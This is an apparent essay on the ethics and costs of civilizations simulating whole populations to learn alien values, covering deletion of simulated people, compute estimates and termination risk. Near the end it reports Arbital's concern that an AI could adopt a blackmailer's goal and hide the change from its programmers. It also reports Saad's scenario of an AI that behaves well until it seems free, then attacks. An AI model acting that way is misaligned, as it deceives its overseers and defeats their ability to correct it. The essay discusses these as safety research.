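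This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Some philosophers respond that an act can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody in particular, because the alternative would have contained better lives. Others conclude that such an act isn't wrong. Roberts (2017) argues in *Modal Ethics* that we can't judge one possible world without also considering others, including some whose populations have nobody in common with ours.

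A modeler can change the world after people are born, which parents often cannot do. If a famine is about to start in the year 2950, the modeler can add rain, and the same Velans will exist but be better off. The non-identity problem therefore does not excuse letting them starve. The modeler's actual reason for not intervening would be that a history with miraculous rain is a poorer guide to what real Velans would value.

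A few Velans may have lives so terrible that it would have been better for them never to have lived. Most people think it is wrong to knowingly create such a person but don't think anyone has a duty to create happy people, a view called the procreation asymmetry. One explanation is that a miserable person has a complaint about being created, but if a happy person is never created, no one exists to be deprived. Possibilists think there is someone who could have been happy, so they must say instead that this person isn't conscious and so can't feel the loss.

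Whether the run is justified depends largely on how strictly one applies the asymmetry. Suppose 100 billion Velans live during the 3,000 years. For 99% of them, life is worth 10 units of well-being, and for the rest it is worth −50. The total is 990 billion − 50 billion = 940 billion units. Someone who adds up well-being would favor the run even if the modeler learned nothing from it. But if happy lives are never a reason to create people, only the billion terrible lives count, and the modeler needs a very good reason to go ahead.

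The strict version also seems to imply that ordinary parenthood is wrong, since any large generation will include some terrible lives. In a less demanding version, happy lives can compensate for terrible ones but are not a reason to create anyone. The modeler could then run the simulation to learn from it, provided that enough of the Velans had good lives.

If the Velans exist anyway, these arguments apply only if another instance of a life adds to the total. It does if Duplication is true, and the billion terrible lives are then as bad as they would be for an actualist. If Unification is true, an exact rerun adds neither the bad lives nor the good ones.

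### Is deleting them killing?

Once the modeler has recorded the Velans' values, it deletes all ten billion who are still alive. They feel nothing and never know what happened. Arbital asks readers to imagine learning that they are part of a superintelligence's thoughts about life on a planet like Earth, and that it is about to shut them down because they are no longer informative enough. It says they "would probably be annoyed."

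The modeler can't justify deleting the Velans by saying that they owe it their whole lives, or that it never planned to run the simulation past the year 3000, though this might justify having created them. A couple who had a child only because they planned to kill it at 30 couldn't defend the killing by saying that the child would otherwise never have lived. Once the Velans exist, the modeler is choosing between two futures for the same people, so the non-identity problem no longer applies.

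On the most common account, death is bad because it deprives someone of a future they would have enjoyed. A healthy Velan of 30 might lose 50 good years, which makes her deletion about as bad for her as a painless death would be for a human. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus would say her deletion can't be bad for her because she won't be there to suffer from it, but they would have to say the same about the painless murder of a human.

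It is less clear when a simulated person dies. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) describes a researcher called Bob who pauses a simulation, goes to lunch and resumes it. The people inside notice nothing, so a pause is not a death. But suppose Bob loses the hard drives, and ten years later a student recovers them and restarts the simulation. If the simulated people died when Bob lost the drives, the student has brought them back to life. It seems more natural to say that they were never dead, and that pausing is harmless as long as someone eventually resumes the simulation. That is one advantage of storing simulated people instead of discarding them, a possible precaution that Arbital mentions. But if nobody ever restarts the simulation, the Velans lose as much of their future as if the modeler had deleted them.

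The modeler could also delete the Velans but keep the program and its starting conditions. Because the program is deterministic, running it again would recreate all ten billion. Under Duplication, this would be a terrible way to save them, since everyone who suffered in the previous 3,000 years would suffer again in a second instance.

If the Velans exist elsewhere, some of them may live on in a history that is identical up to the year 3000 and then continues. Lewis considered a similar thought about ordinary desires, that if you don't get what you want, a counterpart will. He replied that we care about ourselves, which seems right to Cresswell (2005). A Velan who wanted to see her daughter grow up would take little comfort in learning that someone just like her would do so in another world.

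But if two runs are identical until one of them stops, it is disputable whether a Velan in one run and the matching Velan in the other are different people. Bostrom leaves this question aside, noting that one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one, so we can't work out the number of people by counting experiences. Suppose the modeler deletes 999 of its thousand identical runs and lets the last one continue. If each run contains its own ten billion people, the modeler has killed nearly ten trillion. If a person is instead a pattern that can exist in many places at once, the modeler has killed nobody, because every Velan is still alive in the last run. This defense is much weaker if the thousand runs have different histories, because many of the deleted Velans would have no exact copy in the run that continues.

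## How much computing would this take, and how many minds would it make?

Nobody has measured how much computing it takes to simulate a civilization, so any estimate has to rest on rough guesses. The usual starting point is *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), which estimates how much computing a civilization near the physical limits on computing would need to rerun human history.

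### One history

Bostrom first estimates how much computing it would take to simulate one brain. One estimate starts with the computing needed to replicate the function of a piece of the retina that scientists already understand, then scales up to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. Another, based on the number of synapses in the brain and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Simulating the inner workings of each synapse might take more. But brains probably do a lot of redundant work to make up for unreliable parts, and a computer with reliable parts could skip it.

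Bostrom assumes that 100 billion people have lived, for an average of 50 years each. A year has about 32 million seconds, so at the highest of these figures the mental history of humankind takes

100 billion × 50 × 32 million × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations

Bostrom's own totals are lower. The 2001 draft gives at most 10³⁵, because it counts only 3 million seconds in a year and then makes the product ten times too small. The 2003 published version corrects the length of the year and gives 10³⁶, but its numbers actually multiply to about 10³⁷. He says an error of several factors of ten wouldn't matter much to his argument.

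He uses an estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, which could simulate all of human history in 16 millionths of a second. This estimate is far below the known limits. The engineer Eric Drexler designed a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ operations a second. Enough of them to fill the Earth's volume would perform about 10⁴⁸, though the design leaves out cooling and power.

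### A survey of 10,000 histories

One history provides little evidence of how common a value is. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that a civilization could run many simulations of other possible civilizations to estimate how they are distributed. With 10,000 independent histories, the estimated share that hold a given value would usually be within one percentage point of the true share.

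That takes 1.6 × 10⁴¹ operations, or about a sixth of a second on one planet-sized computer (a hundredth of a second with Bostrom's published figure). Either way, the survey covers 10¹⁵ human lives, 10,000 times as many as there have been on Earth. If brains simulated at this level of detail are conscious, answering this one question creates that many conscious people.

Looking for rare civilizations takes longer. Running three million histories would give a 95% chance of finding a kind of civilization that arises once in a million histories. This would take 47 seconds and cover 3 × 10¹⁷ lives.

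These figures assume the histories are independent. Tallinn's method of running shared history once saves computing, but histories with the same past tend to end up alike. Suppose the modeler runs 100 separate beginnings, each with 100 endings, and half the variation in values comes from the beginnings. The 10,000 endings are then only as informative as about 200 independent histories, and the estimate could easily be off by seven points.

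### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation covers only human brains. Bostrom thinks simulating their surroundings would add little computation. People take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second through their senses, which is tiny compared with the activity in their brains. The simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, sketch the stars, and fill in microscopic details only when somebody used a microscope. If someone noticed a mistake, it could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

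But this is enough only to fool the inhabitants, and a modeler studying possible partners also wants the history to come out right. A drought or a new virus can change a society even if nobody observes its cause. The modeler could insert such events at random if it knew how often they occur and how severe they are. But editing people's memories whenever something went wrong would distort the values it was trying to learn about.

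Animals could add much more. Tomasik expects a realistic simulation to include pets, farm animals and the larger wild animals, at least while people are watching them, and perhaps every living cell. He points out that most of the neurons on an Earth-like planet belong to invertebrates, many of which have short lives and may die painfully. As an illustration, he supposes that wild animals have 10,000 times as much total experience as humans. If simulating them also took 10,000 times as much computing, the survey would take 26 minutes.

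A modeler that didn't know what a typical Stone Age planet looked like might have to start with the first animals, more than 500 million years ago. The last row of the table assumes that modeling all the animals alive at any given time since then takes as much computing as modeling 80 trillion human brains, which is 10,000 times today's human population.

| What the 10,000 histories include | Operations | Time on one planet-sized computer |
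|---|---|---|
| Human brains, at 10¹⁴ operations a second each | 1.6 × 10³⁸ | 0.00016 seconds |
| Human brains, at 10¹⁷ operations a second each | 1.6 × 10⁴¹ | 0.16 seconds |
| Human brains at 10¹⁷, plus animals during human history | 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ | 26 minutes |
| 500 million years of animals | 1.3 × 10⁵¹ | 40 years |

Some of the longer runs would never produce a civilization. If only one run in a thousand produced one, collecting 10,000 civilizations would take 40,000 years on one computer, or about two weeks on a million. The number of people would stay about the same, but the number of animals would be a thousand times higher.

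### A partner as large as the modeler

Early civilizations are easy to simulate because little computing happens in them. A mature civilization is harder to simulate because it could be running a planet-sized computer, which performs as many operations in one second as it would take to simulate 63,000 human histories. A modeler reproducing such a partner step by step would have to reproduce all those operations too.

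Nesting simulations doesn't get around this. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that running a simulation doesn't let a computer perform more operations in a given time. Tomasik says that emulating a planet-sized computer would probably take at least one more computer of that size, and Bostrom thinks that simulating even one mature civilization might take too much computing power. The modeler must therefore stop before its partner matures, describe the mature phase with a more abstract theory, or simulate only the small part of the partner that decides whom to help.

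The same limit applies to mutual modeling. Suppose civilizations A and B have equal amounts of computing, and each devotes a share s of it to modeling the other. If A's model is faithful, the simulated B devotes a share s of its own computing to modeling A, so the simulated A gets s² of the real A's computing, the B inside that gets s³, and so on. When s is 1%, these shares are 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. The total is still 1%, because each share is part of the one before.

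If A and B have equal computing power and each uses 1% of it to model the other exactly, A's model of B would run 100 times more slowly than B, and the simulated A inside that model would run 10,000 times more slowly than the real A. After a century, A would have simulated one year of B's existence and less than four days of its own. A can avoid this slowdown only by leaving out part of the simulation, as programs do when they stop a chain of simulations at random or prove something about each other instead.

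Adding partners doesn't increase the total computing used at the second level. If A divides its 1% equally among 1,000 partners, each simulated partner gets 0.001%. Each then devotes 1% of its share to modeling others, so the models within models together still get 0.01%.

A small share of a huge computer can still run many minds. If s is one in a million, the second level on a planet-sized computer gets 10³⁰ operations a second, enough to run ten trillion human brains. The third level could run ten million, and the fourth only ten.

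Tomasik quotes an argument that simulators would shut down any simulated world that was about to run simulations of its own. If every world ran a million others, there would be 10⁹⁶ simulations after 16 levels, 10,000 times the number of bits the physicist Seth Lloyd thinks the universe could hold. The number of simulations therefore can't keep growing at that rate, but the original computer wouldn't necessarily fail. A simulated computer can use only what the level above provides, so the people using it would have to run fewer simulations or wait longer for results.

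### How large a survey is worth running?

A sixth of a second is so short that a mature civilization might as well run a larger survey. To see how large, suppose that half of all civilizations value art, half value happiness, and helping either group has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of help does the same amount of good. The modeler should then divide its help in proportion to how common each value is. If it estimates that 51% value art, the error does as much damage as wasting 0.02% of the help. An error of 0.1 percentage points does as much damage as wasting 0.0002%.

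With n histories, the expected damage is 1/(2n) of the help. If one history takes a share c of all the modeler's resources, n histories take nc. The total of the two is lowest when

n = √(1/(2c))

Suppose the modeler has one planet-sized computer for a billion years and uses some of its computing for research and the rest to help others. If it simulates only human brains, c is 5 × 10⁻²², so it should run about 30 billion histories. This takes less than six days, or 16 trillionths of its computing, and covers 3 × 10²¹ lives. The table adds two variations. When there are many values, the 1 inside the formula's square root becomes the number of values minus one.

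| What the modeler studies | Histories worth running | Share of computing | Human lives simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, human brains only | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| A million values, human brains only | 3 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Two values, with 500 million years of animals | 4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions, but in general, a civilization with more computing should simulate more people while using a smaller share of its computing to do so. For example, a civilization with 100 times as much computing should run ten times as many histories, so the share it uses for them is one tenth as large.

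Reducing the computing each simulation needs has a similar effect. If each history took a hundredth of the computing, the modeler would run ten times as many, using a tenth as much computing in total but creating ten times as many people. Tomasik raises the related worry that if we live in a simulation, reducing wildlife may lower the computing it needs and lead the simulators to run more simulations. He adds that simulators who only want to learn something may need a limited number of runs and not use all the freed computing for more.

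The survey could also be much smaller than the table suggests. Running more histories reduces random error, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about how life usually begins or how societies work. If such a mistake puts the answer off by one point, there is little reason to run billions of histories to reduce random error to a thousandth of a point. An abstract theory that predicted values from a few facts about a species could replace most, or perhaps all, of the runs.

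How often the modeler repeats the research matters even more. The basic survey of 10,000 histories takes a sixth of a second, so repeating it every year would use five billionths of one computer's time, while repeating it every second would use 16%. A modeler seeking broad cooperation has little reason to repeat the survey, because no news arrives from beyond the horizon and it could send the results to all its colonies. It might update them when it found a better theory or met real aliens. A civilization that wanted to follow the changing plans of many particular partners would have to keep its models running, which could take as large a share of its computing as it was willing to use.

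### Tomasik's one in a million

Tomasik guesses at the share directly. In a part of his essay about whether altruists should focus on the near or distant future, he defines F as the fraction of all experience in mature civilizations' computers that occurs in detailed simulations of planets close to colonizing space. These simulations must include most of the planet's people and animals, so one person in a mostly fake world doesn't count. A year of a typical human's experience counts as one unit, and simpler minds count for less.

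He guesses that F is one in a million. He supposes that one part in 10,000 of all simulated experience occurs in reruns of early history, and that 1% of this covers the period just before a civilization spreads into space. He admits that the share of computing might be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵.

F covers simulations run for any purpose, including science and entertainment, so modeling for trade would make up only part of it. F also measures experience rather than computing. If only 1% of a civilization's computing produced experience, an F of one in a million would correspond to about one part in 100 million of its computing.

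F also doesn't describe a typical civilization. Tomasik gets his one part in 10,000 by imagining, for example, a 0.05% chance that mature civilizations devote 20% of their simulated experience to early history. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) explains how an unlikely possibility can dominate an average in this way. His example has a 90% chance of no simulated people like us and a 10% chance of 100 for every real one. The expected number is then ten for every real person, even though there are probably none.

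Commenters on *thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, a forum post about judging charities, think F is probably far too high or too speculative to use. One argues that if the future is worth 10³⁰ times as much as this century, nearly all simulated experience should belong to the distant future. If the future also contained 10³⁰ times as much experience, an F of one in a million would mean 10²⁴ simulated centuries like ours for every real one.

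A larger civilization could run proportionally more simulations, so the size of the future alone doesn't settle the question. But a civilization that only wanted information would have no reason to. In the simple calculation above, with only human brains and two values, it stops after 30 billion histories. If its resources grew a trillionfold, it would run only a million times as many. For research alone, one in a million therefore looks much too high for a civilization with vast resources, unless each history takes an extreme amount of computing or the civilization keeps following individual partners.

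Another commenter objects that most of the beings simulated so far are characters in games such as *World of Warcraft* and *StarCraft*, which are nothing like our history. Guesses about what future simulators would want are therefore very speculative. The objection is weaker for acausal trade, which gives a specific reason to simulate realistic histories, but it is a fair criticism of any confident figure for F. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) uses a similar quantity and allows that it may be close to zero.

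Tomasik accepts that F could become extremely small if civilizations had enough computing to run every early history they found interesting. But he thinks it would stay above zero, because a few civilizations might value such simulations for their own sake and keep running them after they had nothing left to learn. F would then be at least the share of all computing that these civilizations controlled, multiplied by the fraction of it they spent on the simulations. He guesses that this minimum is probably no lower than 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰.

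Even a tiny share could mean that most people who seem to live in an early civilization are simulated. If one early civilization in a thousand matured and each ran one survey of 10,000 histories, there would be ten simulated histories for every real one.

### Modeling costs and payments

A civilization that finds out what its partners want must then provide it, which could take far more resources than the research. In Matolcsi's plan to save humanity from an AI, the simulated takeovers are part of the modeling, and the 10 planets that an AI receives for sparing its makers are part of what must be provided. In the example with art and happiness, a civilization that valued art would spend half its resources on the other group's values, about 30 billion times what it spent on its survey.

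How many minds the modeler creates by keeping its side of a trade depends on what the partner values. Turning a star into paperclips for a partner that values them creates none. Suppose instead that the partner wants there to be as many happy people as possible, and the modeler devotes 1% of a planet-sized computer to simulating them for a billion years. At 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain, the computer could run 10²³ people at a time. If each lived for 50 years, there would be 2 × 10³⁰ lives, more than 600 million times as many as in the survey of 30 billion histories.

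The simulated lives would also be different. A history simulated for research must include realistic amounts of famine, war and grief, but if the simulation is what the partner gets from the trade, it can contain whatever the partner wants. Tomasik expects emotions in scientific simulations to be about as strong as ours, but thinks those in simulations valued for their own sake could be far more intense. If 0.01% of future experience were 100 million times as intense as life on Earth, the average would be about 10,000 times as intense. Simulations made for a partner could therefore contain much more happiness than research simulations, or much more suffering if the partner wanted that.

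The same simulation can both inform a modeler and give a trading partner something it wants. If some distant civilization values detailed reruns of early history, a modeler could help it by running them. The modeler might first simulate histories to find out whether such civilizations are common. If they are, it might keep running histories long after it has learned all it needs. Abstract theories could replace the initial survey, but they couldn't replace the reruns that the partner wants.

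## Should a civilization limit or refuse such modeling?

A mature civilization could survey thousands of histories so quickly that it has little reason to limit such modeling just to save computing power. It might still limit it out of concern for the people in its models or for its own safety, and the main drawback would be less accurate predictions.

### If the modeler is a model

A civilization that can simulate others should ask whether someone is simulating it. Thomas argues that each of us is much more likely to be simulated than not. In a 2010 passage that Oesterheld quotes at length, Paul Almond, who wrote about decision theory, argued that if our civilization decides not to run simulations, that is evidence that similar civilizations decide the same, including any that might be simulating us. By evidential reasoning, declining therefore lowers the probability that we are simulated.

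Oesterheld points out that the effect may be negligible. Suppose each willing civilization simulates 10,000 histories like ours, and our decision to decline lowers our estimate of the share of willing civilizations from 50% to 25%. Simulated histories would then outnumber original ones by 2,500 to 1 instead of 5,000 to 1, so the chance that we are simulated would fall only from 99.98% to 99.96%. It would fall to 50% only if all but one civilization in 10,000 declined. That is close to the second possibility in Bostrom's simulation argument, that almost no mature civilization runs many such simulations.

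Almond also suggested that a civilization could instead run many simulations and treat the people in them kindly. It could protect them from extinction, for example, or give them an afterlife. Doing this would be evidence that other civilizations do the same, and so that we are in a simulation whose creators treat us kindly. A civilization that didn't yet have the computing power could set up a legal or corporate framework to make sure its successors ran such simulations.

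The argument for kindness still works when simulations vastly outnumber original civilizations. If we are almost certainly simulated, our treatment depends on how simulators behave. If our kindness raises our estimate of the share of simulations with kind simulators from 40% to 50%, our estimated chance of good treatment rises by almost ten percentage points, however many simulations there are.

A causal decision theorist would reply that we are either simulated already or not, and that nothing we do now can change this. Oesterheld adds that Almond's idea mainly concerns people who care about copies of themselves. Someone who simply wants less suffering has a reason to treat simulated people well even without that idea.

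### The risk of being switched off

The philosopher Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that running simulations could get us killed. He imagines Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will rerun her past life millions of times with different chance events. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use the program herself. Margaret wants to see the results, but she can't tell whether she is the real Margaret or a simulated one whose run will end if she decides to use the program.

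Greene assigns 1 to using the program in the real world, −1 to using it in a simulation and being terminated, and 0 to not using it. If Margaret decides to use it, the real Margaret probably decided the same, in which case there are millions of simulated Margarets and only one real one. Her expected payoff is then very close to −1, so an agent following evidential decision theory would not use it.

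If Margaret follows causal decision theory, using the program seems more likely to kill her the more confident she is that she will use it, and safer the more confident she is that she won't. Some causal decision theorists conclude that their theory recommends neither choice.

Greene thinks civilizations face a similar risk. Simulations within simulations could require more and more computing, and the simplest remedy is to terminate the program. He compares this to the Large Hadron Collider, where research should have continued only for extreme benefits if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the planet. If termination would be a million times as bad as the research would be good, running simulations is worthwhile only when the chance of termination is below about one in a million.

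The simulators might not need to terminate us, since they could let our simulations run slowly. Greene accepts that they might allow some nesting, or change our world so that we never ran simulations, but such changes could ruin their research. They might also move us to a paradise when they ended the simulation, a hope he compares to speculative theology.

The risk also depends on when simulators usually stop. The survey imagined in *Our Reality* ends before anyone has a working superintelligence, so a mature civilization would know that it wasn't in such a survey. It would still have to worry about simulators who, like Margaret, stop only when someone is about to start a simulation. Nobody knows how common either kind of simulator is, so it is hard to show that the risk is below one in a million.

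### Modeling a hostile mind

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists several dangers for an AI that models alien civilizations. The AI might commit mind crime, or simulate a hostile superintelligence so well that the simulated mind escapes and gains influence in the real world. It might come to believe that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it, and that its true surroundings are whatever that superintelligence wants them to be. It might also give in to blackmail, for example by adopting a paperclip maximizer's goal and hiding the change from its programmers because it predicts that the maximizer would otherwise do something terrible.

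A simulated mind can escape only if it is running, so a sufficiently abstract model avoids that danger. But blackmail requires only a prediction that someone would make the threat, so a civilization that replaced all its simulations with arguments or proofs could still be blackmailed.

Arbital advises the builders of the first advanced AI systems to design them not to think about aliens at all. According to Arbital, no known task would require an AI with limited goals to think about distant superintelligences. But such a design would be difficult, because a capable AI would naturally wonder about aliens.

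Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, finds the concern about hostile minds unconvincing. He thinks it would matter only if AI research on Earth were so slow that asking an AI to speculate about aliens was a much better way to build powerful AI. An AI with that much computing power would also think about how to think, so the question would be whether it could judge its own weaknesses accurately. He says we essentially have to solve that problem anyway. He adds that people who raise strange concerns without strong evidence make it easier for others to dismiss AI safety as crazy.

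A reply to Christiano describes a narrower danger. A very capable AI might have goals that lead it to use only a fraction of its abilities. If it models a smaller, hostile mind that has no such limits, that mind could be more dangerous than the AI. The reply agrees that this isn't one of the first risks to explain to people who are already sceptical.

Christiano's point about slow research doesn't help a mature civilization that studies aliens on purpose. His other point still applies, since the civilization would need to know which minds it could safely contain. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) discusses testing dangerous AI systems in nested simulations. If a system behaved well until it seemed to be free and then attacked, it would still be inside a simulation. This works as long as the system can't tell which level is real.

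Critch is more reassuring about the dangers of thinking about acausal trade. In *Acausal normalcy*, he says he believes that no powerful "information hazards" about the subject stand up to clear and careful reasoning. An information hazard is knowledge that can harm people who learn it. He has heard that thinking about acausal trade damaged some people's mental health, but he mostly blames how others presented it, especially their focus on the worst possible trades.

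One commenter asks whether Critch checked with other researchers before publishing this opinion, and another thinks humanity is too unprepared for norms among civilizations to protect it. However, a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* supports Critch by pointing out that a person can understand a decision theory without implementing it, and so can understand how a threat is supposed to work without responding to it.

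Threateners also need a reason to make threats. Suppose a threat brings in 100 units if the victim gives in, and takes 1 unit to carry out if the victim refuses. The threat is worth making if its chance of success is more than 1 in 101, or about 1%. A civilization that always refused would therefore attract no threats from anyone who could predict it accurately. But if threateners knew only that 5% of civilizations like it gave in, they would threaten it anyway. The civilization should still refuse, because giving in would be evidence that similar civilizations give in too, which makes threats more profitable.

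Critch's argument is most convincing when applied to people who merely think about acausal trade. It doesn't show that a civilization could safely simulate a hostile superintelligence in full detail.

### What would restraint cost?

A civilization that refused to run any simulations would give up a potentially valuable source of knowledge. Saad observes that we understand little about how a society's values change, and that historical data are sparse and noisy. Simulated populations could provide much more data. A superintelligent AI might find a better research method first, but Saad doesn't think we can count on that.

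A civilization could avoid creating most of the simulated people by running fewer histories. In the earlier example with two values, the ideal survey included 30 billion histories. A survey of 10,000 would create three million times fewer people, and its errors would do as much damage as wasting 0.005% of the civilization's help, or 0.5% with 100 histories. But a small survey could miss rare values. If each history ends with a single dominant value, 10,000 histories can't reveal more than 10,000 values. Running the part that histories share only once, as Tallinn suggested, would further reduce the number of people but make the results less independent.

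A civilization could also rely entirely on an abstract theory. If its theory overestimated the share of civilizations that value art, at 60% instead of the true 50%, the loss would equal wasting about 2% of the help. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* thinks a rough model of all civilizations together could provide a fair amount of the information in full simulations, much as concepts like "government" and "economy" help us predict human behavior. Another commenter expects some simulations to be worth running anyway, because every method has diminishing returns. Without simulations, a civilization might never think of some unfamiliar value, and those who held it would get no help.

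Refusing to simulate could do more harm to deals with particular partners. Suppose abstract models predict a partner's decision correctly 70% of the time, and simulations 95%. Abstract models are then good enough if help is worth 100 times what the giver gives up. If it is worth only twice as much, predictions must be right at least 75% of the time, so a civilization that refused to simulate would lose the deal.

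One possible compromise is to simulate only decision-makers in detail. A model of the 100 leaders and 5,000 contacts in the earlier example would contain about two million times fewer detailed minds than a model of ten billion people. It might predict a government's response to an offer quite well. It would predict the civilization's long-term values less reliably, because it could miss a religious revival or a protest movement that began among ordinary people.

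The modeler could instead keep the whole population but try to prevent its suffering. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests guessing the results of computations that involve suffering rather than running them. Saad similarly suggests that researchers might replace the animals and patients in experiments with simulated subjects that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences.

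Leaving suffering out of a simulation might work for testing a drug, but a civilization's values can depend on what its people have suffered. If a famine taught the Velans to share food, a modeler that skipped the famine would have to guess how it changed their values, which is what the simulation was supposed to show. Greene calls this the relevance problem. A modeler could safely remove only suffering that didn't affect what it wanted to learn, such as the pain of a dying animal that nobody saw. It might not know in advance which suffering that was.

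A modeler can store simulated people instead of deleting them without losing accuracy, because it already has its results. It could also let them live on in better conditions, as in Almond's afterlife. If each of 10,000 histories ended with ten billion people alive, running all of those people would take 10³¹ operations a second, or a hundred-billionth of a planet-sized computer's capacity. An afterlife wouldn't undo the famines and wars they had lived through, however, and a test that could certify the models as free of minds would be better.

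### Promises that nobody can check

A civilization that cares about suffering everywhere will want others to limit their modeling too. Since it can't observe what they do, it can count on a limit only if they have their own reasons to respect it. These reasons vary with the limit:

| Limit | What a civilization gains by ignoring it | How far others can count on it |
|---|---|---|
| Running fewer histories | Slightly better estimates of common values | Quite far, if it simulates only for research |
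| Using abstract models | Knowledge of unfamiliar values and better predictions of particular partners | Quite far for broad cooperation, less for individual deals |
| Simulating only decision-makers in detail | A better understanding of popular movements | Only if it mainly wants to predict governments |
| Keeping simulated lives good | A more accurate picture of how hardship shapes values | Not far |
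| Storing people or letting them live on | A tiny saving in computing and memory | Quite far, if it cares about simulated people at all |

An agreement to run no harmful models would be harder to keep. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible on Earth, Saad gives about a 5% chance that humans will universally enforce a ban on them, and about a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing they are conscious. These are rough guesses, and they concern people who can inspect one another's computers, which distant civilizations cannot do.

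A civilization could try to predict whether its partners were keeping such an agreement. If it simulated them in full, it would have to reproduce their models too, and might create the very minds it wanted to protect. It could avoid this by using an abstract theory of how civilizations treat simulated minds, but then it couldn't identify an unusual civilization that broke the rules.

Critch suggests that civilizations could promote some norms by refusing certain kinds of trade, as in an embargo. This might discourage a civilization that wanted to trade and expected others to predict its behavior, but not one that valued harmful simulations for their own sake and wanted nothing from anyone else.

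Evidential cooperation doesn't require anyone to check whether others cooperate. In Oesterheld's earlier calculation, a civilization that chose to cooperate could expect ten million more to do the same. If restraint had the same effect, and each of these civilizations would otherwise have run a survey covering 10¹⁵ lives, it could expect 10²² fewer simulated lives. This effect grows with the number of simulations each civilization would have run, so Oesterheld's doubt about Almond's argument doesn't apply.

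However, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* notes that this link probably weakens as agents become less similar. A civilization's restraint may therefore be weak evidence of restraint among those that see nothing wrong with harming simulated people. Those civilizations would refrain only if they wanted something else in return and expected others to provide it.

The parties would also need to agree on which models are harmful. A civilization that accepted integrated information theory could emulate billions of people on conventional computers and sincerely believe it had kept its promise. A rule that limited the level of detail would be easier to interpret, but no level is an obvious focal point.

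Other civilizations may already have rules about such modeling. *AI creation and the cosmic host* suggests that powerful civilizations, superintelligences or simulators may have preferences and agreements that prevail across the cosmos, and that humility may be a better attitude for us than acting only on our own convictions. If such agreements cover simulations, a young civilization should learn their terms before running any. It would have to model the parties to do so, and it would be safer to start with an abstract model.
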